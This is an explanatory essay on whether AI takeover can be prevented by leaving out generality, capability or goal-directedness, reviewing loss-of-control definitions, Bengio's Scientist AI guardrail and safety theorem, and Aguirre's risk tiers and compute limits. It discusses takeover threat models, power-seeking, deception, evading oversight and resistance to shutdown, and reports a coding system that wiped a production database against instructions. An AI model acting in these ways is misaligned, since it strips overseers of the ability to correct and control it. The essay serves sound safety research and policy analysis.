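# Whether removing generality, capability or goal-directedness prevents AI takeover

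## What the three properties are and what counts as a takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes, and people cannot take that power back. This has not happened, but the worry is old, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each raised a version of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes wide disagreement among experts. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

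Nobody yet knows how to give a powerful AI goals that reliably match what people want. One proposal for preventing AI takeover tries to avoid this problem by never building the kind of AI that could take over. It rests on the three-property claim: an AI can take control from people only if it is general, highly capable and goal-directed at once, so leaving out any one of the three is enough. Versions of this claim, with slightly different lists of properties, appear in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Aguirre (2025). Bengio and colleagues name intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, and treat narrowness as a limit on intelligence. Aguirre names intelligence, generality and autonomy.

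### Generality, capability and goal-directedness

Generality is the range of tasks and situations a system can handle without retraining. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, has almost none. A large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) has a lot. Some people call these models narrow because their first stage of training consists of one task, predicting the next piece of text. Aguirre thinks this is a mistake, since predicting text well takes so many different skills that training on this one task produces a general system.

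An early scheme by Morris and colleagues classed AI systems as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected to this binary and replaced it with five levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the highest level covers every cognitive task that people do, in every domain. Under Morris and colleagues' scheme, a system can count as general without a body, but it must have some grasp of its own limits, such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification.

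Capability is how well a system performs the tasks it can handle, compared with skilled people. This comparison is rough, because people differ enormously and an AI may far exceed them at arithmetic while trailing them elsewhere. Aguirre distrusts the phrase "human level" for this reason. Only some skills matter much for a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists planning and acting independently, deception, inferring what people believe, evading oversight, persuasion, and self-replication, among others. A program could predict protein structures better than any laboratory and still have none of these skills. Capability and generality overlap, since a system that is good at everything on the list is already fairly general.

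Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system picks its outputs because of the outcomes they will cause. Bengio and colleagues test for it by asking whether, all else being equal, the system prefers one state of the world to another. For example, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) has no preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it has one if its developers artificially give one category twice the weight of another. By this test, a language model that has only learned the patterns of human text is not goal-directed. Developers usually go on to train it to follow instructions and to produce answers that human raters like, and this further training adds some goal-directedness.

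Affordances and autonomy are related to this property but distinct from it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as sending messages, running code, spending money or moving machines. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who has no affordances and cannot act on the world, however intelligent they are. Autonomy is how long and how freely a system acts without a person approving its steps. It depends more on how the system is configured than on the tools it has. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) makes this point by contrasting a model that describes investment strategies with an agent that carries out the trades.

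Three familiar systems show how far the properties can come apart.

A chess engine plays better than any human and does nothing else. It is goal-directed, since it chooses moves for the positions they lead to and ranks winning above losing. But it ranks only board positions. Its search does not represent its power supply, so nothing in it favours moves that would keep the engine plugged in.

A chatbot that answers one question at a time has the opposite profile. It answers questions on law, cookery or Portuguese grammar, often very well. Aguirre reported that by March 2025 the best models scored around 90 per cent on a test spanning 57 academic subjects, roughly what a specialist would score in each. Training may have given the chatbot a tendency to please, but it doesn't pursue any project from one answer to the next. The profile also depends on the set-up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who grade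 autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately, give different profiles to ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chat program and Claude 3.5 equipped with tools.

A thermostat is hard to classify. It counts as an agent under a textbook definition that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reproduce from Russell and Norvig (1995), because it perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors. It fails a later definition in the same collection, by Shavit and colleagues (2023), which requires actions that serve goals over an extended period without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. It is best described as having a trace of goal-directedness. It steers a room toward one temperature, but it follows a fixed rule and doesn't weigh consequences, so it will keep heating with the window open. It also runs unattended for years, so a system can be highly autonomous with very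 little goal-directedness.

The properties vary separately, at least in machines like these. This may not hold at the highest levels, and Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one tends to raise the others.

### Takeover and loss of control

Takeover is one kind of loss of control, a wider category that covers cases in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether or not any AI sought that result. Writers disagree about where loss of control begins. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the two definitions that had the broadest consultation behind them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and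 colleagues applied both definitions to a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's production database although its users had told it to change nothing. The case arguably meets the Code's definition, but it does not meet the Report's because the users easily regained control.

They also noticed that "no clear path" left it unclear whether a case would count if people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. The 2026 edition settles this by requiring that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) has one of the more permissive definitions. It defines control as being able to set goals and attain them, so people can lose some of it to AI far below superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything).

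The routes to takeover also differ. In active loss of control, AI systems work against oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that oversight lapses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly separates adversarial cases from accidental ones. Its accidental cases include societies that depend on AI until they lose the skills to manage without it, and interacting agents that drain an energy supply or a financial market before anyone can step in. The distinction matters in practice because accidents need something like a circuit breaker, while an adversary calls for escalating countermeasures.

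Takeover is an active, severe and irreversible form of loss of control, but the worst loss of control need not be a takeover. Stix and colleagues reserve the label "strict" for events of maximal severity and permanence, such as human extinction, and a malfunction with no aim behind it could in principle cause one without anyone taking over. Gradual disempowerment is a harder case. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises the argument, made by Kulveit and colleagues, that small improvements in AI could reduce human influence without any coordinated power-seeking. People might agree to every step and object only once they could no longer reverse it. That would be loss of control, but it becomes takeover only if AI systems act to acquire the power, or to hold on to it when people want it back.

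Removing one of the three properties could prevent takeover without preventing every loss of control. Suppose developers removed goal-directedness from every AI system. The standard account of takeover relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because both help it achieve that goal. This account doesn't apply to systems without goals. But a society could still come to depend on such systems, and they could still malfunction. Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions might occur even if researchers had solved the problem of giving AI the right goals. Bengio and colleagues claim only that removing one property would mitigate "most categories" of loss-of-control risk.

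In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 experimental studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength of the evidence and not an estimate of the odds. They assessed only power-seeking AI, although under their definition an unpredictable system with no goals could also escape control. Their verdict therefore applies to something close to takeover and provides very little evidence about other kinds of loss of control.

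### One AI, or the whole arrangement

The claim is also ambiguous about what must have the three properties. On the single-system reading, a takeover requires at least one AI that is general, capable and goal-directed by itself. On the whole-arrangement reading, a takeover requires that the AIs, the ordinary software around them and the people running them together have the three properties.

An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how the two readings differ. Suppose a language model has learned only to continue human text, and someone writes a goal into its input. The model's output is then a sample of what a person with that goal would plausibly write next. A scaffold, which is ordinary software, can feed the model observations, prompt it for the next action, carry out that action and report the result back. The model has no goal of its own and the scaffold is a few pages of code,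 yet the loop they form pursues the goal. A takeover by such a loop would refute the single-system reading but fit the whole-arrangement reading. A defender could reply that the loop is really one AI, but that would mean adopting the whole-arrangement reading.

The whole-arrangement reading is hard to deny because it is such a weak claim. Any arrangement that overcame human resistance would have to cope with many kinds of situation and outdo skilled people at some of them, so generality and capability follow almost directly from the definition of takeover. Goal-directedness is a little more open to dispute, but once the definition excludes accidents and drift, something in the arrangement must have kept it directed toward power, even if that was a human. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for this, noting that a person might design or instruct an AI to undermine control. Ascribing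 aims to a collection of parts is not odd either, since philosophers of group agency, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention, study ant colonies and corporate boards as agents.

The claim is safely true of the whole arrangement, but that does not help a designer much. The developer of a question-answering model can test whether the model pursues goals, but not what strangers will connect it to next year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system opportunity. The environment includes how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do, and whoever deploys the system decides most of that. Scenarios may also involve one AI or many, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*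 (2026) makes explicit, so inspecting a single product could not cover them all. A regulator or an operator who can see a whole deployment can make better use of the whole-arrangement reading, but the safety then comes from supervising the arrangement, not from the design of any part of it.

### What "removing" a property means

In most real proposals, "removing" a property means keeping it below some level rather than eliminating it. A chess engine has almost no generality, and the question-answering system that Bengio and colleagues propose is meant to have almost no goal-directedness. But a system with almost no capability would be useless, because it would perform every task badly.

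Bengio and colleagues accept that their properties are matters of degree, so they restrict two of them in their own design instead of relying on one. They claim less about narrow agents, writing that some risk always remains but that limits on capability may make it small enough for people to operate such agents safely.

The "below some level" version needs much more support than the "zero" version, because someone has to set the level, measure a system against it and make sure the system stays under it. Governments have tried this for capability, using the amount of computation spent on training as a stand-in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can now also improve results by using more computation while the model runs, which a training threshold does not count. Goal-directedness can also rise after release, as the scaffold shows. A safe level of one property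 may not stay safe when the others change. A thermostat's trace of goal-directedness is harmless, but the same trace might not be in a system that could run a company. This depends largely on whether the properties act like separate thresholds, multiply together, or make up for one another.

Researchers disagree about whether removing one of the three properties is enough to prevent a takeover. Some, including Bengio and colleagues and Aguirre, think it is, and they usually have individual systems in mind. Others think the properties cannot be separated, because training that makes a system very general and capable also makes it pursue goals, or because users will quickly supply the goals themselves. A third group accepts that each system might continue to lack a property, but argues that systems that each lack one could together carry out a takeover.

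If a general, superhuman model stayed free of goals through years of training and heavy use, that would be strong evidence against the view that the three properties are inseparable. It would not reassure people who expect another machine, or whoever operates the model, to supply the goals.

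## The Scientist AI argument that removing one pillar is enough

Bengio and colleagues state the three-property claim most clearly in a 2025 paper, which uses it to justify a design called Scientist AI. The proposed system would be general and capable, perhaps answering questions about the world better than any person could, but it would have no goals.

A proposal like this works only if a system without goals is safe and training can produce a very capable system without goals forming by accident. The 2025 paper argues for the first condition. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to establish the second mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

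### The argument from three pillars

Bengio and colleagues start from the idea in decision theory that an agent is something that makes choices. They describe three pillars of agency, each of which can give a system more or less room to choose. Affordances give it more actions to choose from. Intelligence gives it more thoughts to choose from, because a system that knows more can consider more options and aim its actions better. Goal-directedness lets it choose what to value.

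The Scientist AI argument depends on goals being arbitrary. A goal here means a preference between outcomes, and the system could just as well have preferred the other outcome. For example, a chess program built to lose would need the same knowledge of chess as one built to win. Estimating a probability involves no such choice, because the evidence determines which estimate is right.

A goal also has to be stored, because it is an arbitrary choice. A system can work out a fact again from the evidence, but it can't work out which goal it had, so it needs a persistent state to keep track. An agent's state may also hold beliefs about its surroundings and itself. Together with sensors and short-term memory, this gives the agent situational awareness, an understanding of where it is and what is happening to it. A designer can therefore make goals harder to sustain by wiping the system's memory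 after every question. This isn't a complete safeguard, because a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same between questions and could store a goal.

The argument then goes:

1. An entity is an agent only if it makes choices in all three senses.
2. The dangers in question, among them deception, self-preservation and power-seeking, require an agent of this kind.
3. So eliminating any one pillar is enough to mitigate "most categories" of loss-of-control risk.

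Step 1 is a definition, so the argument depends on step 2, which is convincing for goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues argue that control can be lost when developers specify a goal badly, when an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training, or when it seizes control of its own reward signal. These mechanisms and instrumental convergence all require an AI that has a goal.

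The other two pillars, affordances and intelligence, are harder to remove. A question-answering system has few affordances, but its answers inform people who do act, and Bengio and colleagues concede that this alone would be worrying if the system had goals. Removing this channel would require a system that nobody listens to. On intelligence, they grant that several narrow agents might collude. The paper claims that removing any one pillar is enough, but it supports this much better for goal-directedness than for the other two.

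Besides the claim about "most categories", Bengio and colleagues make the stronger claim that removing one pillar eliminates agency altogether. This follows from their definition of an agent, but it doesn't follow that every danger is eliminated too. Their design also limits affordances to reporting probabilities, because they think safety measures need redundancy. Developers wouldn't need that redundancy if they could be sure of removing a pillar completely.

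### A world model and an inference machine

One of Scientist AI's two parts is a world model, which takes observations and generates theories that might explain them, stated in ordinary or formal language as chains of cause and effect. It weighs the theories by Bayes' rule, favoring short theories that predict the data well. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight. Bengio and colleagues also rely on this weighting to suppress theories that contain a hidden agenda, since an agenda makes a theory longer and usually makes its predictions worse.

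The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. For example, given the question "Will this drug lower blood pressure?" and the answer "yes", it might return 0.7. It averages over all the theories that remain plausible. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will cause a disaster. Ordinary training may produce a network that relies on the reassuring theory, because both score the same. The inference machine should return a probability of disaster of about one half.

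Given the data and the starting weights, a question normally has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to pick an answer that served some purpose. Real networks only approximate that probability, however. And if a question assumes something with zero probability, the calculation divides zero by zero and any answer is as good as any other. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system refuse contradictory questions, and extremely improbable ones when harm could result.

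Forecasts can also influence what they predict. A trusted forecast that a bank will fail could start the run that ruins it, while a forecast that it will survive could keep depositors calm. Either would come true, so a system optimized only for accuracy would in effect decide what happened to the bank. The 2025 paper's remedy is to ask about an imaginary setting in which the AI has no influence, for example one in which someone deletes the answer before anybody reads it. In that setting, the forecast can't affect the bank. But because it describes a world in which nobody saw it, it may be wrong once people do. A second copy of the system would judge whether releasing the answer could do harm.

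The full design would be trained from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate human writing may have absorbed human drives. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to fine-tune existing language models to estimate the risk of other AIs' actions. They acknowledged that their methods for generating theories had so far worked only in particular domains, on theories short enough for fairly small networks. Nobody had shown that these methods would scale.

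### Recording text as "someone claimed X"

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues considered whether the predictor, their name for the part that returns probabilities, might develop goals that nobody specified. They call this implicit agency and trace it to the current practice of training models to imitate people and then rewarding them for answers that people like.

The Scientist AI proposal would relabel the training data to keep the predictor from imitating it. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that someone said something, with the source and date. The paper gives the example of a Flat Earth Society web page, which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The dataset records that the society said this in 2025, and the predictor should assign a negligible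 probability to the claim itself. In the same way, a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off becomes evidence that an author wrote such a story, so the predictor has to explain the plea and doesn't practise making it.

Outside mathematics and science, almost all text consists of claims, so a predictor might learn what people say without learning much about what is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to include "X is true" among the hidden causes that could explain a record that someone claimed X. They expect the truth of X to be a useful explanation, because one fact can explain what many people say in many places and languages. They acknowledge that this assumption needs testing. It seems safer for the boiling point of water than for subjects on which people's loyalties explain their claims better than the facts do. They do not promise that the predictor will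 converge on the truth about moral questions.

The labelling process is also unfinished, since the paper lists requirements for it but gives no completed algorithm. This is a large gap because somebody has to decide, across an enormous body of text, what counts as a direct measurement, and a table of results in a journal is also a claim that someone measured something. The safety argument assumes that labelling errors will be rare and that the system will become less certain when data is doubtful.

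### Consequence-invariant training

Consequence-invariant training rules out the second habit, rewarding models for what their answers bring about. The training objective, the method of updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep must not favour a predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and its score depends only on how closely it matches the probabilities that the data support. It may learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, and its score falls if those forecasts are inaccurate, but not because the consequences are bad. If its answers change the world, developers can include records of those changes in the dataset for a later round of training.

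This rule is stricter than it may sound. A company that released two versions of a predictor and kept the one customers preferred would break it, even if the training code never included a reward.

Bengio and colleagues also formalize the idea using symmetry. Swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss leaves the past unchanged and gives a future that was equally likely in advance. Training is consequence-invariant only if it treats a predictor the same as its counterpart with heads and tails swapped for those tosses. A training rule that rewarded predictors for making coins land heads would treat the two differently, so it would not be consequence-invariant.

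Bengio and colleagues illustrate what the symmetry prevents with a marker that moves randomly left or right along a line. The published forecast shifts the odds of each step. A predictor that fully respects the symmetry cannot steer the marker from every side toward a chosen point on the right, because it would have to pull equally hard toward the matching point on the left. It could still steer the marker toward the centre, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the predictor's questions can express them, which they don't analyse. The requirement also applies only to the training process. Real networks make lopsided errors, especially early in training, so some predictors will favour certain outcomes by accident. Bengio and colleagues need a further argument that these accidents won't add up to anything dangerous.

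### The guardrail and the safety bound

That argument assumes that the predictor's answers reach people only through a guardrail. Designers first describe a harmful event, *H*, in ordinary language. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software asks the predictor how likely *H* is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the answer doesn't. It compares the log-odds, where the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The software withholds the answer if

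log-odds of *H* if released − log-odds of *H* if withheld ≥ *α*

where *α* is a threshold that the designers choose. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of *H* from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, the log-odds rise by about 0.69. A rise from one in a million to two in a million gives the same figure, so for rare events the threshold limits how many times larger the risk becomes. The rule also takes withholding to be the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues note that settings where silence is itself dangerous need a separate analysis.

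The guardrail uses the predictor's own estimate of harm to decide whether to block an answer, so a predictor can do damage only if it gives a harmful answer and also underestimates the harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. They measure this rise with the ideal probabilities, which a perfect reasoner would reach from the same data.

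The Scientist AI argument covers only harms that a single mistaken answer is unlikely to cause. It applies fairly well to takeover, since gaining lasting power over people who resist would probably take many steps. It applies less well where one answer could be enough, such as a working recipe for a weapon.

If a harm takes many steps, the predictor has to misjudge many of them, always in the same direction. An example in the Scientist AI argument is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot, where *H* is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, each of whom the chatbot leads astray over 100 critical turns of conversation. The predictor must therefore wrongly pass 10,000 turns as safe. Let *p* be the fraction of predictors that make any given error and *m* the number of errors needed. If the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be *p*ᵐ, which is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ when *p*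 is one in a hundred and *m* is 10,000.

This number is far too reassuring, because a neural network's errors aren't independent. A predictor with a general blind spot for gradual manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. If one predictor in a hundred had that blind spot, the probability would be closer to one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only a heuristic and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But without the figure, their case that the danger is rare is much less vivid.

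Their result, Theorem 5.26, covers every stage of training. It sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the ideal probabilities overall. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. At any training step *t*,

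chance that the predictor at step *t* is dangerous ≤ *C* × *R*

For example, if at most one predictor in a million were dangerous in any band and training multiplied that share by at most 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. If training could multiply the share by a million, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that *C* exists and then adds up the bands. Whether the theorem is reassuring depends on the sizes of *C* and *R*.

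The case for a small *R* is a counting argument. A predictor answers a vast number of possible questions, so it can be slightly wrong in countless ways, and only a few of them fit together into a plan that leads to *H*. Under further assumptions, the dangerous share shrinks exponentially as the number of ways to err grows. Bengio and colleagues admit that this can break down if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss, so they require training to give significant weight to questions about harm. This helps, but designers would have to know in advance which questions matter.

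The case for a modest *C* rests on consequence-invariant training. Because no reward encourages harmful outcomes, training could favour dangerous predictors only if dangerousness happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as how well a network fits the data. This is a reasonable argument against large effects, but it doesn't provide a numerical estimate of *C*.

They concede that nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly. Researchers could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors within one band, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim. The bands that matter for a finished system are also the hardest to sample, because a random network almost never predicts well.

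The safety case also assumes that the ideal predictor would be safe behind its guardrail. The per-answer threshold doesn't guarantee this, since many small risks can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of *H* by 0.01 and the effects simply added, the odds would grow about 22,000 times. Bengio and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the system to check or assume that the ideal predictor is safe. Readers who doubt the claims about *C* can rely instead on a simpler result, that with enough computation the predictor approaches the ideal one and inherits its safety. That result doesn't cover the predictors that training passes through on the way.

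### What the argument leaves out

The 2026 argument covers only the danger that a predictor develops harmful aims of its own. It does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, doctored data, adversarial questions, or groups of interacting predictors. The theorem defines danger by the ideal probabilities rather than by what is actually true, so a predictor that overlooks a hazard still counts as safe if the data contain no hint of it.

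The proof doesn't cover agents built around the predictor, which is its most important exclusion for the three-property claim. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an external scaffold that receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, while the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms of those actions before they are carried out. The system as a whole then has goals even though the predictor has none. The 2025 paper warned that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. Lu and Bengio therefore treat the predictor as one layer of protection among several, alongside independent checks and limits on what the agent can access.

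If its assumptions hold, the proof supports one version of the claim by giving reasons to think that a general and highly capable system could stay free of hidden goals.

### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues address the objection that any capable system with a lasting aim will seek resources and resist shutdown, even if the aim is only to predict accurately. They reply that training does not reward the predictor for its effects on the world, because the dataset is fixed before training begins. A network could still pick up an aim that training never rewarded, and researchers call such a network an inner optimiser. Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimiser would have to produce the same coordinated pattern of underestimated harm as any other dangerous predictor, so the bound already covers it. That is true, but their answer to one of the most serious worries about advanced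 AI therefore depends on *C* and *R*, whose sizes nobody knows.

Another objection is that a network may encode information that its answers don't reveal, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. In the proposed design, the longer form of reasoning uses explicit statements in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. A made-up justification should lead to inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a partial solution, because a network might encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

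Critics might also argue that a purely predictive system will lose out to systems that run experiments, search databases and use tools. The reply is to put these activities in the scaffold, where people can read the code and audit the criteria. This may well keep the system competitive, but it adds the kind of agent that the proof excludes.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are still a problem in the 2026 design. The predictor treats its own released answer as something set from outside, which leaves a single correct probability for each question. When several forecasts would each come true if published, the scaffold picks one by explicit criteria, such as lowest predicted harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which studies such forecasts and presents itself as complementary to Scientist AI, also places the choice between them in the scaffold. Someone still has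 to decide what happens to the bank, but the decision is now visible. That would make the design safer only if people examined the criteria.

### Whether such a system exists

None of these publications reports a trained Scientist AI. LawZero (2026), the Montréal nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, announced the mathematical argument with the claim that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The paper supports a weaker claim, because its accuracy results hold only as data and computation grow without limit, and they assume that training converges on the right probabilities. LawZero does say in the announcement that the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

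LawZero describes experiments it proposes to run and lists agents built on the predictor among its current research. Lu and Bengio still write of "design requirements". Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper interim test, fine-tuning an existing language model on relabelled data. Good results would be encouraging, but that model would already have learned to imitate people, and the safety argument is about a predictor that has never learned to do so.

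## Aguirre's proposal to ban only the combination of all three

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, proposes rules based on the three-property claim that every developer would have to follow, whereas adopting the Scientist AI design is voluntary. The rules would be strictest for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, and would leave most other AI legal.

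### The triple intersection and Tool AI

Aguirre distrusts the phrase "human level", so *Keep the Future Human*'s *Executive summary* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the best humans. In *Keep the Future Human*'s *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he points out that no single person meets this standard, because it describes what a large group of top experts could do together.

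Aguirre's "intelligence" is roughly capability. He replaces goal-directedness with autonomy, so his version depends on whether people oversee a system's actions, not on whether the system prefers some outcomes to others.

Aguirre uses the term Tool AI for systems that lack at least one of the three properties and that people can control. A more capable system needs more control to qualify. He compares Tool AI to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but isn't inherently unsafe in the way a pet tiger is.

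The least worrying systems have only one of the properties. The examples in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Engineering the future* are an auction bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (capable). Systems with two properties are more useful, but Aguirre considers them riskier and expects them to need major efforts to manage. In *Keep the Future Human*'s *How to not build AGI*, he gives three examples:

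- a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but has limited abilities
- a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow
- a highly capable general system that is passive, meaning that it can do little without a person

Aguirre's answer to whether people could manage powerful Tool AI is "a clear…maybe". He expects such AI to bring misuse, impersonation, job losses and manipulation even if it never leads to a takeover.

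### Five risk tiers

Aguirre would regulate systems more strictly the more of the three properties they have. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* contain the following scheme, in which a safety case is a documented argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

| Tier | Systems covered | Required for training | Required for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
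| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and other safeguards |
| RT-4 | Above either limit on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

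The proposal's only outright ban is in RT-4, which applies to systems that exceed limits on computation. A company could legally build a system strong in all three properties if it stayed under those limits and satisfied the regulator. The proposal is therefore less of a ban on the combination than Aguirre's talk of closing the "Gates" to AGI suggests.

The other tiers require a regulator to judge whether each property is strong. Strong intelligence means expert-level performance on the tasks a model does best or, for a general model, on a broad range of tasks. Strong generality means a wide scope, success at tasks the model wasn't specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in RT-1. He rates MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games without being given the rules, as strong in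 both generality and intelligence. MuZero would therefore need registration and audits that GPT-4 would not.

Strong autonomy means carrying out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It also covers any system that people could easily adapt to work this way, which makes the test hard to apply. If a company sells an expert-level general model that only answers questions, a customer could write a short program that lets it carry out long projects. If that counts as easy, the model belongs in RT-3, and so would nearly every general model at that level. If it doesn't, customers could turn an RT-2 product into an RT-3 system in an afternoon.

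Aguirre acknowledges that counting how many of the three properties a system has can also understate its danger. He suggests that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, because people might misuse it.

### Liability and its safe harbours

Regulation is slow, and Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. He wants legislators to clarify liability first.

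Under ordinary fault-based liability, victims generally have to show that a company did something wrong. Strict liability, which the law already applies to explosives and wild animals, removes that requirement. Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the full damages from any company responsible for a product, and leaves the companies to divide the cost among themselves. Aguirre would apply both to companies that create or host highly general, capable and autonomous systems, but not to end users. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in some cases.

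A developer could use a safe harbour to return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it is guaranteed to be safe and controllable. An agency or accredited auditor would have to approve the safety case. Systems that used at most a tenth of the computation allowed by the limits would also qualify, and their developers would need only credible estimates. Aguirre hopes that companies would respond by waiting to build full AGI until they could make it trustworthy.

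The safe harbours apply the three-property claim almost directly, since lacking any one property qualifies a system. But their definitions differ slightly from those in the tiers. A system is "weak" for liability purposes if it falls below expert level at its intended tasks, whereas the tier test is based on the tasks it does best. A model sold for casual conversation that can also write software and prove theorems at expert level could therefore be weak under the liability rule but strong under the tier rule.

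### Limits on computation

The limits on computation don't require anyone to judge a system's properties. Under Aguirre's proposal, developers would have to report any model that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) in training or ran faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The law would prohibit anything above 10²⁷ FLOP in total or 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Aguirre estimated in March 2025 that the leading models had used 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in training, so the limit would allow ten to a hundred times more.

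The total includes the computation used to produce a model's training data. If a company used a huge model to generate data for a small one, the small model's total would include the computation used to train the huge model.

The speed limit would restrict some systems far more than others. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person, so the limit would allow one system to process 10,000 to 100,000 streams of text simultaneously at that speed. But he also estimates that OpenAI's o3 needed around 10²⁰ FLOP per second to match human speed on a set of reasoning puzzles, so the limit would allow only about one copy of o3 working in that way.

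Enforcement could be relatively simple because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Aguirre proposes chips that stop working unless a supervising body regularly renews their permission to run. He concedes that computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Computation distinguishes narrow systems from general ones only because narrow systems usually need less of it. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4.

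Better algorithms also weaken the limits. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, a model that needed 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only about 10²⁵ in five years, the level at which reporting begins. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limits, but he concedes in *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?* that it will eventually be hard for rules based on computation to separate work on Tool AI from work that might produce AGI.

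### How the two lists of properties differ

Bengio and colleagues also name three properties, but their list divides systems differently.

| | Aguirre | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Generality | Part of intelligence |
| Performance on those tasks | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Preference between outcomes | Not listed | Goal-directedness |
| Available actions | Not listed separately | Affordances |
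| Acting without human oversight | Autonomy | Not listed separately |

A chatbot might answer questions at expert level in most subjects but have no tools and forget each conversation. Its developer trained it to give answers that human raters liked. By Aguirre's criteria, it is general and intelligent but passive, so it lacks one of the three properties and could qualify as Tool AI. By Bengio and colleagues' criteria, it is intelligent, and it is also goal-directed because training on human ratings gives a model preferences. The only property on their list that it might lack is affordances, and it can still influence anyone who reads its answers.

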